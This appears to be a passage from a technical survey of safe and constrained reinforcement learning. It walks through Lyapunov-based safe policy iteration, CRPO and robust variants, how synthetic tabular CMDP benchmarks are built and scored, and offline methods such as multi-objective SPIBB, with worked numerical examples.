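CPO checks one predicted total, while *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) turns that total into a condition that can be checked separately at each state. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable.

In their method, a Lyapunov function $L(s)$ works like an allowance for the cost still to come from state $s$. The allowance in the starting state must be at most $d$. A new policy then has to satisfy, in every state,

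$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Bigr]\le L(s).$$

In words, the expected cost of the next step plus the expected allowance after it must fit within the current allowance. Applying the inequality again at each later step shows that the policy's total cost from the start is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $d$. (Chow and colleagues write this for episodes that end within a fixed time, without discounting.)

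The allowance comes from a feasible baseline policy. If the baseline costs less than the limit, the difference is slack, and the simplest method spreads it evenly over time. Safe policy iteration takes a known model and a feasible policy as inputs and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the baseline's expected remaining cost from each state, and its slack $d-V_c$.
2. Set $L(s)$ to the baseline's remaining cost plus an extra cost of $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d-V_c)$ for every remaining step.
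3. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected return that satisfy the condition above, valuing later steps by the baseline's return.
4. Use the new policy as the next baseline.

The output is the last policy. On the machine, starting from always resting, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Extra cost $\epsilon$ | New probability of running | New cost | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
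| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 3.45 | 4.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.618 | 4.60 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.646 | 4.90 | 5.44 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.653 | 4.98 | 5.51 |

The cost approaches 5 without exceeding it. Chow and colleagues prove that every later policy is feasible and that the return never falls, provided the first policy is feasible and all values are exact.

Safe policy iteration can stop short of the optimum. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent can choose to run at each. Each run adds 1 to the cost, and the expected total cost can't exceed 1. Running gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 2 at the second, so the best policy runs only at the second and gets a reward of 2. If the baseline never runs, the first round produces a policy that runs with probability one half at each step. This policy reaches the cost limit with an expected reward of 1.5. The method can't transfer the first step's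 share of the limit to the second, so the policy never improves again.

How the algorithm distributes the slack also matters. The paper's general version uses a linear programme that maximises the sum of the extra costs over all states, which puts all the slack on the state that the baseline visits least. For the machine, this state is "cooling", where waiting is the only action, so the slack is useless and the machine keeps resting for ever.

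Chow and colleagues prove an optimality theorem, but it requires a baseline policy very close to an optimal one. For the theorem to apply in their test grid, with a horizon of 200 steps and a constraint limit of 5, the two policies could differ by at most about 0.00006 in total variation in any state. They concede that this condition is hard to verify, and they rely on experiments to show that the returned policies are good.

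### The obstacle-grid comparison

The main planning experiment uses a grid of 25 by 25 cells, or 625 states. An agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal on the opposite side. Each move gives a reward of −1 for the fuel used, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell. Every step on an obstacle has a safety cost of 1, and the expected total must not exceed 5. Chow and colleagues varied the share of cells with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged 20 trials for each setting.

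All methods knew the transition probabilities. Besides the Lagrangian method and the exact linear programme, the rivals included two older ways of replacing the limit with a stricter one:

- The step-wise surrogate divides the limit by the horizon, so the expected cost of the next step may never exceed 5/200, or 0.025. Each neighbouring obstacle adds 0.0125 through the risk of slipping, so an agent can stand beside at most two obstacles at a time.
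- The super-martingale surrogate plans with an upper bound on the remaining cost that never falls below the full limit of 5 before the episode ends.

Chow and colleagues plotted the results as curves and described them in words:

| Method | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Both surrogates | within the limit | close to that of the initial, most cautious policy |
| Safe policy iteration | within the limit at every density | good at every density |
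| Safe value iteration | within the limit | near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrangian | over the limit when obstacles were dense | near-optimal in most settings |
| Linear programme | within the limit | optimal |

Safe value iteration is a variant that updates the value estimates and the allowance together. Chow and colleagues attribute both its decline and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems.

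The linear programme solves this task exactly, so safe policy iteration is worth using here only if it is faster. On a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, each iteration of either safe policy iteration or safe value iteration took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 iterations, or about 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed 200, or about 5,000 seconds. The linear programme took more than 9,500 seconds. But it has only 14,400 variables, so much of that time may be due to the solver, a general-purpose SciPy routine.

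In a second experiment, neural networks estimated the values from samples, so the proof of feasibility no longer applied. The agents started from a randomised policy and observed either their position or an image of the grid. Once the Lyapunov methods found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and was more likely to break the limit during training, even though Chow and colleagues chose its multiplier by an extensive search.

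### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) needs neither a feasible start nor a local constrained problem. Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, reduce the whole procedure to a switch. The inputs are any initial policy, the limits and a tolerance $\eta$:

1. Estimate the return and every cost of the current policy.
2. If every cost is at most its limit plus $\eta$, store the policy and take one ordinary step to raise the return.
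3. Otherwise, pick any cost that is too high and take one ordinary step to lower it, ignoring the reward.

After $T$ iterations, CRPO draws one of the stored policies at random and returns it.

The two-armed bandit on which NPG-PD cycles, with a cost limit of 0.3, shows how CRPO differs. Suppose $\eta=0.02$ and each step multiplies or divides the odds of arm 1, the costly one, by $e^{0.1}$. If the probability of arm 1 starts at 0.5, CRPO takes eight cost steps, and the probability then alternates between 0.310 and 0.332 indefinitely. Unlike NPG-PD, CRPO has no multiplier that could overshoot.

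CRPO stores only the policy with probability 0.310, so it returns that one. Drawing a policy at random is much less risky here than for NPG-PD, because the cost of every stored policy is at most $\eta$ above the limit if the estimates are right. A designer who can't accept that excess has to lower the limit by $\eta$ first.

For tabular problems, Xu and colleagues prove that the optimality gap and the violation are both at most of the order of

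$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

This bound depends on $T$ in the same way as the NPG-PD bound, but the NPG-PD bound doesn't grow with the number of states. On the 25-by-25 grid, the extra factor $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ is 50.

The tolerance has to shrink at the same rate as the bound, so the estimates must become more accurate too. Each policy evaluation takes about $T$ steps, so reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps in total. If the estimates are too noisy, CRPO can take a reward step when it should lower the cost, and it can store policies that only appear to meet the limit. For a two-layer neural network of width $m$, the guarantee also has an error term proportional to $1/m^{1/8}$, so halving that term requires a network 256 times as wide.

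Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. They compared it with a primal-dual method, using TRPO for the policy steps in both. Over 10 random seeds, CRPO got within the limits much sooner and then kept the costs almost exactly at them, while the primal-dual method tended to overshoot or undershoot. They used the best step size they found for the primal-dual method's multiplier and set CRPO's tolerance to $\eta=0.5$. They report that CRPO performs well over a wide range of tolerances.

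### Rectified updates for uncertain transitions

Because a robust CMDP can have a duality gap, Ma and colleagues adapt CRPO, which doesn't rely on duality. Their rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO) evaluates every policy under the worst transitions for its return and the worst transitions for each cost. It also keeps a target for the worst-case return:

1. If a worst-case cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, take a step to lower it.
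2. Otherwise, if the worst-case return is below the target by more than the tolerance, take a step to raise it.
3. Otherwise, record the policy and set the target to its worst-case return.

The algorithm takes an initial policy, the limits, the tolerance and a routine for computing worst-case values, and it returns the best recorded policy instead of a randomly drawn one. In the published pseudocode, the third step doesn't change the policy, so the next iteration would record the same policy again. The implementation presumably takes a reward step there as well.

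After $T$ iterations, the optimality gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between two transition models in the range. The bound on constraint violation has the same form. More training doesn't reduce the term in $c$, which Ma and colleagues added after reviewers' comments led them to an error in the first version of the proof. In their two-state example, $c$ is 0.5, but the duality gap that motivates the algorithm is only about 0.027 when the problem is feasible, so the remaining error could be much larger than the duality gap. The proof also assumes that the worst-case values are accurate and that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, even under the worst transitions.

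In one experiment, an agent crosses a 4-by-6 grid. Its moves are reliable in training, but the floor is slippery in the test. RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the agent slips, while CRPO learned the shortest path. In another experiment, a car has to climb a hill without going too fast. RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger than in the nominal model. But CRPO plans only for the nominal model in both experiments, so the results show the value of planning for the worst case, not of avoiding multipliers.

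The comparison with a robust primal-dual method is more relevant, though it covers only one environment. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO achieved a higher return than the primal-dual method while staying within the limit. In another test, CRPO used the same worst-case values as RRPO, but the return of its output policy varied much more. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the random draw of that policy.

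Kitamura and colleagues (2025) instead set a target return and look for a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting the target and all the limits. A binary search then raises or lowers the target. According to Ma and colleagues, this takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations but converges to the exact optimum, whereas RRPO takes $1/\epsilon^2$ and keeps its leftover error. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* points out that binary search fails when the worst-case values are noisy, because a single wrong comparison can make it discard the half of the range that contains the right target.

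Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also avoid the binary search. They claim to find a feasible policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after about $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations, with no leftover term in $c$. They report less computing time than the binary-search method when $\gamma$ is large, and better performance when there are many states. The average-cost paper extends the idea to long-run averages and claims the first guarantees for robust constrained problems in that setting.

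## How synthetic tabular CMDPs are built

The proven bounds are too loose to show which algorithm will do best on a particular problem, so researchers also compare algorithms on artificial CMDPs. Because they know the true transition probabilities of these CMDPs, they can score every learned policy exactly.

### What a known model makes measurable

For a given policy $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and let $c_\pi$ list the expected cost of one step in each state. The expected cumulative costs from all the states, written $v_c$, satisfy

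$$v_c = c_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v_c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_c = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} c_\pi.$$

Averaging $v_c$ over the starting states gives $V_c(\pi)$. With 50 states, finding $v_c$ means solving 50 linear equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Using rewards in the same formula gives the return, and the linear programme gives the constrained optimum.

Simulation is much less precise. The cost of a single run of the machine has a standard deviation of 1.4 near the optimum, so estimating the average cost with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 20,000 runs.

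Stored data alone may not show whether a new policy is better or worse than the existing one. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) used hospital records to learn drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and another penalised treatments that doctors rarely give. For one candidate policy, one standard estimator put the penalty at 16.2, worse than the doctors' 13.6, while another put it at 13.1, which is better. The researchers could only find out whether the policy's penalty was higher or lower than the doctors' by treating patients with it. They therefore also tested their method on artificial CMDPs, where they could evaluate policies exactly and control the quality of the data.

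### The recipe

Most random test problems follow the same steps:

1. Choose the number of states and actions. With a few hundred state-action pairs, the linear programme is small enough for an experimenter to solve thousands of instances.
2. Draw the transition probabilities. Different actions must lead to different places, or the choice between them won't matter.
3. Choose a starting state and place the reward where the agent needs a plan to reach it.
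4. Assign the costs so that some of the actions that lead to the reward are expensive. Without this conflict, the best unconstrained policy may already be feasible.
5. Make sure that a feasible policy exists. The experimenter can build in a safe action, or compute the lowest possible cost and discard instances where it exceeds the limit. Discarding instances makes the remaining set easier than the original one.
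6. Set the limit between the lowest possible cost and the cost of the best unconstrained policy.
7. Solve the linear programme and store the optimal return.
8. Repeat with a new random instance, hundreds or thousands of times.

Satija and colleagues use a grid with pits. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning from a fixed dataset under constraints, uses CMDPs with no spatial layout. The table describes both in terms of costs and discounted totals.

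| | Pit grid (Satija and colleagues) | Random CMDP (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| States | 100 cells | 50 |
| Actions | 4 directions | 4 |
| Transitions | a move succeeds with a random probability, otherwise the agent stays | 4 random next states with random weights |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Reward | 1,000 at the goal, −1 at every other step | 1 in a single state |
| Cost | 1 for each action in a pit | random, but 0 for one action |
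| Limit $d$ | 2 | 2 |
| Upper bound on any policy's cost | 100 | 20 |
| Instances in the main test | 100 | 10,000 |

### The pit grid

The agent starts in the bottom-right corner of a 10-by-10 grid and has to reach the top-left corner, which takes at least 18 moves. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3, so an average map has about 30 pits. A shortest path chosen before the pits are placed would avoid every pit between the two corners on only about one map in 430, so the agent has to plan around the pits on each map.

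The generator draws a separate success probability for each cell and direction, and a failed move leaves the agent where it is. Failed moves add travel time, and inside a pit they also add cost, because every action there incurs a cost. If the success probability is 0.5, the agent needs two attempts on average to get out, which uses up nearly the whole limit. Crossing some pits therefore incurs much less cost than crossing others, and a learner has to find out which ones.

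The discount factor of 0.99 keeps a distant goal valuable, since a reward 17 steps ahead retains 84% of its value, compared with 17% at a factor of 0.9. Discounting also provides most of the incentive to take a short path. If every move succeeded, a ten-step detour would reduce the discounted value of the 1,000 goal reward by about 81 but add only 8 in step penalties. Rewards this large are far outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorems on primal-dual methods assume, so an experimenter has to rescale them before using the step sizes from those theorems.

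Satija and colleagues give a pit reward of −1 for each action taken in a pit and set a threshold of −2.0 on it. They describe this as allowing at most two time steps in pits, but the threshold applies to the expected discounted total, so a single run may go well over two steps.

They compute the optimal policy with the linear programme, but the version printed in their appendix needs two corrections. Its inequality requires each pit return to be at most its threshold. With negative pit rewards, this would force the agent to spend *at least* two discounted steps in pits. The printed flow equations also lack the discount factor. Both errors are presumably only in the write-up, not in the code.

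The construction doesn't guarantee that a feasible policy exists. The published description allows the starting cell to be a pit and doesn't specify how the generator draws the success probabilities. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, then on about 7% of maps the agent starts in a pit that costs more than 2 to leave. Further maps would be infeasible because pits surround the agent.

In a later test, Satija and colleagues added more kinds of pit, each with its own constraint, and raised the limit for each kind from 2 to 10 because the problem had become harder. The higher limit makes it easier to find an optimal policy, but differences from the main test may come from this change rather than from the extra constraints.

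### Random CMDPs

Lee and colleagues use a generator that picks four possible next states at random for each of the 200 state-action pairs. It draws their probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with all four parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing the probability among the four states is equally likely. The most likely next state has an average probability of 0.52, so each action has one main outcome but often leads to a different state. If every action could lead to all 50 states, with probabilities drawn the same way, the differences between actions would largely average out.

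The reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The generator chooses this state so that the best policy's expected return from the start is as low as possible. A state picked at random would be one move from the start in about 28% of instances, which would often make the task trivial. The chosen state is hard to reach because the moves that lead there have low probabilities. It is usually not far away, since each state has about 14 possible successors and the agent can get almost anywhere in two moves with enough luck. In the pit grid, the agent has to travel farther, so an algorithm that does well on one generator may do badly on the other.

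The costs of three of the actions come from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which is U-shaped. About a third of these costs are below 0.1 and another third are above 0.9. Confusing two actions can therefore change a learner's total cost much more than it would if all costs were close to 0.5.

The fourth action has zero cost in every state, so a policy that always takes it also has zero cost, and every instance is feasible. In about 71% of states, at least one of the other three actions costs less than 0.1, so a good policy can often take a low-cost action that also leads towards the reward.

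However, the free action is the same in every state. A tabular learner can't exploit this because it treats each state separately, but a neural network could learn from a few states that this action is always safe. An experimenter can prevent this by shuffling the action labels in each state. The free action also gives every instance a Slater constant of 2, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test with lower limits to study the constant's effect.

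Lee and colleagues multiply total costs by $1-\gamma$, which turns them into a weighted average per step. Their limit of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a total cost of $0.1/0.05 = 2$. One action has zero cost and the other three have an average cost of 0.5, so a policy that ignores costs incurs about 0.375 per step on average until it reaches the reward. Such a policy should usually exceed the limit, but the recipe doesn't include a check for this in each instance.

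### The policy that collects the data

Experimenters use both generators to test algorithms that learn from stored data, so they also need a policy to collect that data. Satija and colleagues mix the optimal policy with uniformly random actions, giving the optimal policy a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. This weight controls the quality of the data, but it changes the return and the cost together.

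Lee and colleagues control the two separately:

1. Start from the optimal policy of the CMDP.
2. Make it more random by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, where $Q$ is the expected return after each action and $T$ is a temperature that starts close to 0.
3. Find the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to that of the randomised policy and whose scaled cost is at most 0.09, or at most 0.11 in the other version of the test.
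4. Raise the temperature and repeat until the return has fallen a tenth of the way from the optimum to that of uniformly random actions.

One version provides data from a policy that stays within the cost limit of 0.1, and the other from a policy that exceeds it, with about the same loss of return. This lets the experimenter check whether an algorithm copies the safety of its data. However, the cap sets only an upper bound on the cost, so the "unsafe" policy exceeds the limit only if the randomised policy already had a cost above 0.1.

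Episodes in the data stop after 50 steps in the random CMDPs and after 200 in the pit grid, but the linear programme has no step limit. For an agent that hasn't reached the goal, the steps after the cutoff account for 8% of the total discounted weight in the random CMDPs and 13% in the grid. An experimenter who mixes exact values with averages from these episodes will therefore underestimate the cost of slow policies.

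### Choosing the limit

What a test measures depends on the cost limit, as the machine example shows with limits of 1, 5 and 10. Always running the machine ignores the cost, and always resting it is the most cautious policy.

| Limit | Best return | Best probability of running | Excess cost of always running | Return lost by always resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.17 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5.53 | 0.66 | 5 | 4.47 |
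| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8.95 |

With a limit of 10, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that ignores the cost finds the optimal policy. The test then doesn't measure how well an algorithm handles constraints, and a method that always stays within the limit may do so only because the limit never conflicted with maximizing reward.

With a limit of 1, always resting earns more than half of the best return, so a very cautious algorithm appears to do fairly well. The algorithm must also be more precise, because an error of 0.01 in the probability of running changes the cost by about 6% of the limit, compared with 2% when the limit is 5. With a limit of 5, both extreme policies do badly, so an algorithm scores poorly if it is either reckless or too cautious.

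A limit can also be too tight for any policy to meet. If each rest of the machine had a cost of 0.5 instead of 0, always resting would have a cost of 2.63, the lowest of any policy. No algorithm could then meet a limit of 1, regardless of its quality.

Both published generators use the same limit for every instance, so its tightness varies with the luck of the draw. An alternative is to compute the lowest possible cost $c_{\min}$ and the cost $c_{\text{free}}$ of the best unconstrained policy, and to set

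$$d = c_{\min} + \kappa\,(c_{\text{free}} - c_{\min})$$

with the same $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for every instance. For the machine, limits of 1, 5 and 10 correspond to $\kappa = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $1$. This requires solving two ordinary MDPs per instance. It keeps the constraint equally tight by this measure, as long as $c_{\text{free}}$ exceeds $c_{\min}$. Experimenters who prefer a fixed limit can at least report how often the best unconstrained policy breaks it.

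In the pit-grid test, the limit matters only indirectly. It determines the optimal policy, which is part of the data-collecting policy. Satija and colleagues then test whether an algorithm does at least as well as the data-collecting policy on each objective. A mostly random data-collecting policy can far exceed the limit. If it wandered evenly over the grid and missed the goal for 200 steps, its cost would be about 26. A learned policy with a cost of 20 would then count as safe, even though the limit is 2.

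### Measuring the result

Three numbers describe the policies that an algorithm produces:

- The optimality gap is $V_r^* - V_r(\pi)$, where $V_r^*$ is the constrained optimum.
- The constraint violation is $V_c(\pi) - d$, or 0 if that is negative.
- The share of unsafe runs is the fraction of training runs whose final policy exceeds the limit by more than a stated tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the optimum usually lies right on the limit, so even an excellent algorithm may end a millionth above it.

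The optimality gap means little on its own, because a policy can get a negative gap by breaking the limit. With a limit of 5, the policy that always runs the machine has a gap of −4.47. Scoring policies by the Lagrangian doesn't solve this problem, because at the optimal multiplier every policy for the machine gets the same score.

Lee and colleagues use a normalised score,

$$\frac{V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_D)}{V_r^* - V_r(\pi_D)},$$

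where $\pi_D$ is the data-collecting policy. The score is 0 for a policy that earns as much as $\pi_D$ and 1 for the constrained optimum. They give 1 as its maximum, but infeasible policies can exceed it. If the machine's data come from always resting, always running scores 2. The score is also very sensitive to failures, because $\pi_D$ is already close to optimal. A policy that earns no more than uniformly random actions scores −9, so a few such runs can pull down an average over many good ones.

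Averages of cost can hide violations in a similar way. Suppose a learner trains on the machine with a limit of 5 and ends with a cost of 2 in half of its runs and 8 in the other half:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean optimality gap | 0 |
| Mean cost minus the limit | 0 |
| Mean violation, counting runs below the limit as 0 | 1.5 |
| Share of unsafe runs | 50% |

The algorithm would look perfect from the first two rows, although none of its policies is close to optimal. Lee and colleagues report the mean cost over 10,000 runs with its standard error. The standard error describes how accurately the experiment measures the mean, not how much the policies differ, so these two figures don't show how many policies were unsafe. If half of the policies had a scaled cost of 0.05 and half had 0.15, the mean would equal the limit of 0.1, with a standard error of only 0.0005.

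### Tuning with the answer key

An experimenter who knows the true model can easily give an algorithm help it wouldn't have in practice. Most algorithms have settings, such as step sizes. The experimenter can use the true model to pick the settings that give the highest return while satisfying the constraint, which a user with only samples couldn't do.

Lu and colleagues chose settings in this way on the same two grids they report results for, trying up to 75 combinations for some methods. Suppose an algorithm oscillates forever, and under each setting it has a 5% chance of stopping when its policy happens to pass. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 75 settings passes, compared with 19% for four settings. Plots of whole training runs, which Lu and colleagues provide, would show the oscillation, but a table of final scores would not.

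In one version of their test, Satija and colleagues tuned each method on a single random map. They discarded the settings whose policies did worse than the data-collecting policy on either objective, then used the remaining setting with the largest improvement on 100 random maps. This still relies on true values, but only for the tuning map, so it is closer to what someone with a rough simulator could do. A single map may be unrepresentative, so tuning on several would make the choice more reliable.

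Lee and colleagues set their algorithm's two main parameters with formulas that depend only on the number of stored trajectories. Because they don't tune the parameters for each instance, the scores better indicate how the same formulas would perform on new problems from the same generator.

### Too few instances

An algorithm that is never unsafe on 100 independent instances could still have a true failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 instances, the bound falls to 0.03%. Satija and colleagues' test of additional pit types used only ten random maps, which gives a bound of 26%, too high to confirm that an algorithm keeps its failure rate below the 10% they were aiming for.

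Repeating runs on the same map does little to reduce the uncertainty in an average, because an awkward arrangement of pits affects every run on that map. The main pit-grid averages contain 1,200 results for each method and dataset size, but these come from 100 maps, each used under 12 combinations of data quality and user preferences. Treating them as 1,200 independent trials could make the error bars up to 3.5 times too narrow.

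Larger tests are practical for tabular problems. Satija and colleagues report that their slower methods take about five seconds per run, so 10,000 runs would take about 14 hours on one processor.

An experimenter can also design a problem by hand to trigger a particular weakness in an algorithm and then inspect the policy state by state, as Lu and colleagues do with cliff world and deep-sea treasure. But two such problems give no estimate of how often the algorithm would fail on others.

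### Starting states that do the exploring

The choice of starting state can make a problem much easier. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells and a reward at the end, and the agent has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that ends the run. An agent that acts at random from the first cell reaches the reward about once in a million runs. If each run starts in a random cell, it succeeds about once in 20 runs, because some runs start close to the end.

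A uniform start also gives the learner data on dangerous states that a careful agent would never enter, so the learner can measure their costs without having to risk going there. This is harmless when an algorithm knows the model or receives exact values, but it undermines a test of exploration. Both random generators avoid the problem by starting every run in the same state, unlike the two grids of Lu and colleagues.

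## Learning a constrained policy from a fixed dataset

A hospital or a factory may have years of records but no way to let an algorithm experiment. Offline constrained reinforcement learning learns a policy from such records alone. Each record contains a state, an action, its reward and cost, and the next state. The learner has to estimate the return and cost of policies that did not produce the data, and it can't correct a bad estimate by trying the policy.

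*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a common form of the problem:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le d, \qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the policy that collected the data, and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. An ordinary CMDP does not have this second condition, which matters here because estimates are reliable only near the data. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) describes how, without it, the new policy leads to situations that the dataset hardly covers, and the errors compound into constraint violations.

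### Why an estimated limit fails

Even a dataset that covers every action equally can mislead a learner. Suppose a machine has 20 fast settings and one slow one. Every fast setting earns a reward of 1 and has a 50% chance of causing one unit of wear. The slow setting earns nothing and causes no wear. If the expected wear must not exceed 0.3, the best policy uses a fast setting 60% of the time.

The learner isn't given these numbers, but it has five recorded trials of each setting. There is a 98% chance that at least one fast setting shows wear in at most one of its five trials. The estimated cost of that setting is then at most 0.2, so the learner uses it all the time, at a true cost of 0.5. With 100 trials of each setting, the lowest of the 20 estimates still averages about 0.41. The learner then runs fast about 74% of the time, at a true cost of about 0.37.

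Each of these estimates is unbiased, but using them to choose actions introduces bias, because maximising return subject to a limit on estimated cost favours actions whose estimated cost happens to be too low. More states and actions give the learner more chances to choose such an action.

Lee and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated reward often do less harm than errors in the estimated cost. A learner still chooses the better action despite reward errors as long as that action gets the higher estimate, but it compares the estimated cost directly with the limit.

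### Multi-objective SPIBB

One remedy is to depart from the data-collecting policy only where there is enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced this idea, called SPIBB, for problems without cost limits. It assumes that the learner knows the data-collecting policy, which it calls the baseline. If the dataset contains too few trials of an action in some state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-tested action looks best. For example, if the baseline picks each of four actions with probability 0.25 and two of them are poorly tested, those two keep 0.25 each and whichever of the other two looks better gets 0.5.

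Satija and colleagues extend SPIBB to several objectives, such as reaching a goal quickly and staying out of pits, and replace the fixed threshold with a gradual one. Their algorithm, S-OPT, estimates the transition probabilities from the data and then improves the policy by solving a small linear programme in each state:

$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_k \lambda_k \hat Q_k(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_D(a\mid s)\bigr|\le\epsilon, \qquad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k(s,a)\ge 0 \;\text{ for every } k.$$

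The $\lambda_k$ are preference weights that the user sets in advance, not Lagrange multipliers. $\hat Q_k$ is the estimated value of an action for objective $k$, and $\hat A_k$ is its estimated advantage over the baseline. Costs enter as negative rewards, so a higher value is always better.

The error bound $e(s,a)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trials. For the 100-cell pit grid, the paper's formula gives about $12.5/\sqrt n$ at 90% confidence. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the new policy may move about 1 percentage point of probability from one action to another if each has 10 recorded trials, and about 18 points if each has 2,000.

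The last condition applies to each objective separately, because otherwise a large gain on one could outweigh a loss on another in the weighted sum. Like the Lyapunov condition of Chow and colleagues, it must hold in every state, so the algorithm can't accept a higher cost in one state in exchange for a larger reduction in another.

S-OPT guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on any objective, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. In the pit grid, $v_{\max}$ is 100 for the pit cost and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the bound is $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. Even at $\epsilon=0.01$, the smallest of the three fixed settings in the main test, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, the most any policy can incur. The evidence that S-OPT is safe at these settings is therefore experimental.

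The guarantee is also relative to the baseline's cost, not a fixed limit $d$. To certify that a policy meets a fixed limit, Satija and colleagues suggest adding the estimated change in cost and an error margin to the baseline's cost. If the total exceeds $d$, the algorithm returns no policy.

### Testing a candidate before accepting it

The second algorithm in the paper, H-OPT, holds back part of the data for a safety test:

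1. Use the first part of the data to find a promising policy.
2. Mix it with the baseline in ten different proportions, which gives ten candidates.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on each candidate's value for each objective.
4. Return the best candidate whose bounds all reach the baseline's observed values. If none passes, return the baseline.

The test relies on importance sampling, which gives a recorded episode more weight if the candidate is more likely than the baseline to have produced it. This gets difficult over long episodes. Crossing the pit grid takes at least 18 moves. If the baseline follows a deterministic optimal policy 10% of the time and otherwise moves at random, it picks the optimal action with probability 0.325 at each step. It makes 18 optimal choices in a row about once in 600 million attempts, so the data will almost never contain an episode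 like the ones the optimal policy would produce. Satija and colleagues reduce this problem with a doubly robust estimator, which predicts with a learned model and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction.

H-OPT's confidence level is also approximate. It uses Student's t-test, which assumes that average returns follow a normal distribution, because a rigorous bound proved very conservative. The proof divides the allowed failure probability among the objectives but not among the ten candidates. Picking the best candidate that passes can favour one that did well by chance, as in the example with 20 machine settings, although the ten candidates are mixtures of the same two policies and differ much less than 20 unrelated settings.

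### Results on 100 pit grids

The main test used 100 random pit grids, datasets of 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 episodes, and baselines that gave the optimal policy a weight of 0.1 to 0.9. A run counted as a failure if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either objective, and the target was a failure rate below 10%. Satija and colleagues plotted the rates and described them in words:

| Method | Failure rate | Improvement over the baseline |
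|---|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted sum in the estimated model | high at every dataset size | not a safe improvement, because one objective often gets worse |
| The same, with the advantage condition | high with little data, then falling | more reliable with more data |
| Lagrangian method | high, especially with little data | no reliable safe improvement with little data |
| S-OPT | below 10% at every size when tuned | grows with the data, larger than H-OPT's when tuned |
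| H-OPT | below 10% at every size | grows with the data |

Both columns matter because an algorithm that always returned the baseline would never fail. S-OPT failed more often with $\epsilon=1$ than with $\epsilon=0.1$.

The Lagrangian method comes from Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019). Satija and colleagues found no combination of settings that gave it a low failure rate on small datasets, even though its duality gap had converged. Since the optimisation had worked, the failures probably came from errors in the estimates it used. The method's guarantee assumes that the baseline visits everything that any other policy might visit, up to a constant factor, which can be infinite if the baseline explores little.

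In the smaller test with additional kinds of pit, the results held with up to 16 kinds. With more than 16, both S-OPT and H-OPT were so conservative that returning the baseline was usually the best choice.

Their sepsis test shows how wrong estimates can be for policies that depart from the data. The records cover 20,954 patients, and a policy earns 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise. The doctors' policy scored 64.8. A policy that maximised survival alone had an estimated score of 97.7, which is hard to believe. Survivors stayed in intensive care for 57 hours on average, or about 14 four-hour steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, even a policy that saved everyone would score only about 87 over a stay of that length.

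The estimate rested on little evidence, because the dataset contained only about five examples per state of the treatments this policy chose. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the policy recommended them in 562 of those states. With the same preference for survival alone, S-OPT scored an estimated 66.1, barely above the doctors' score.

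### COptiDICE

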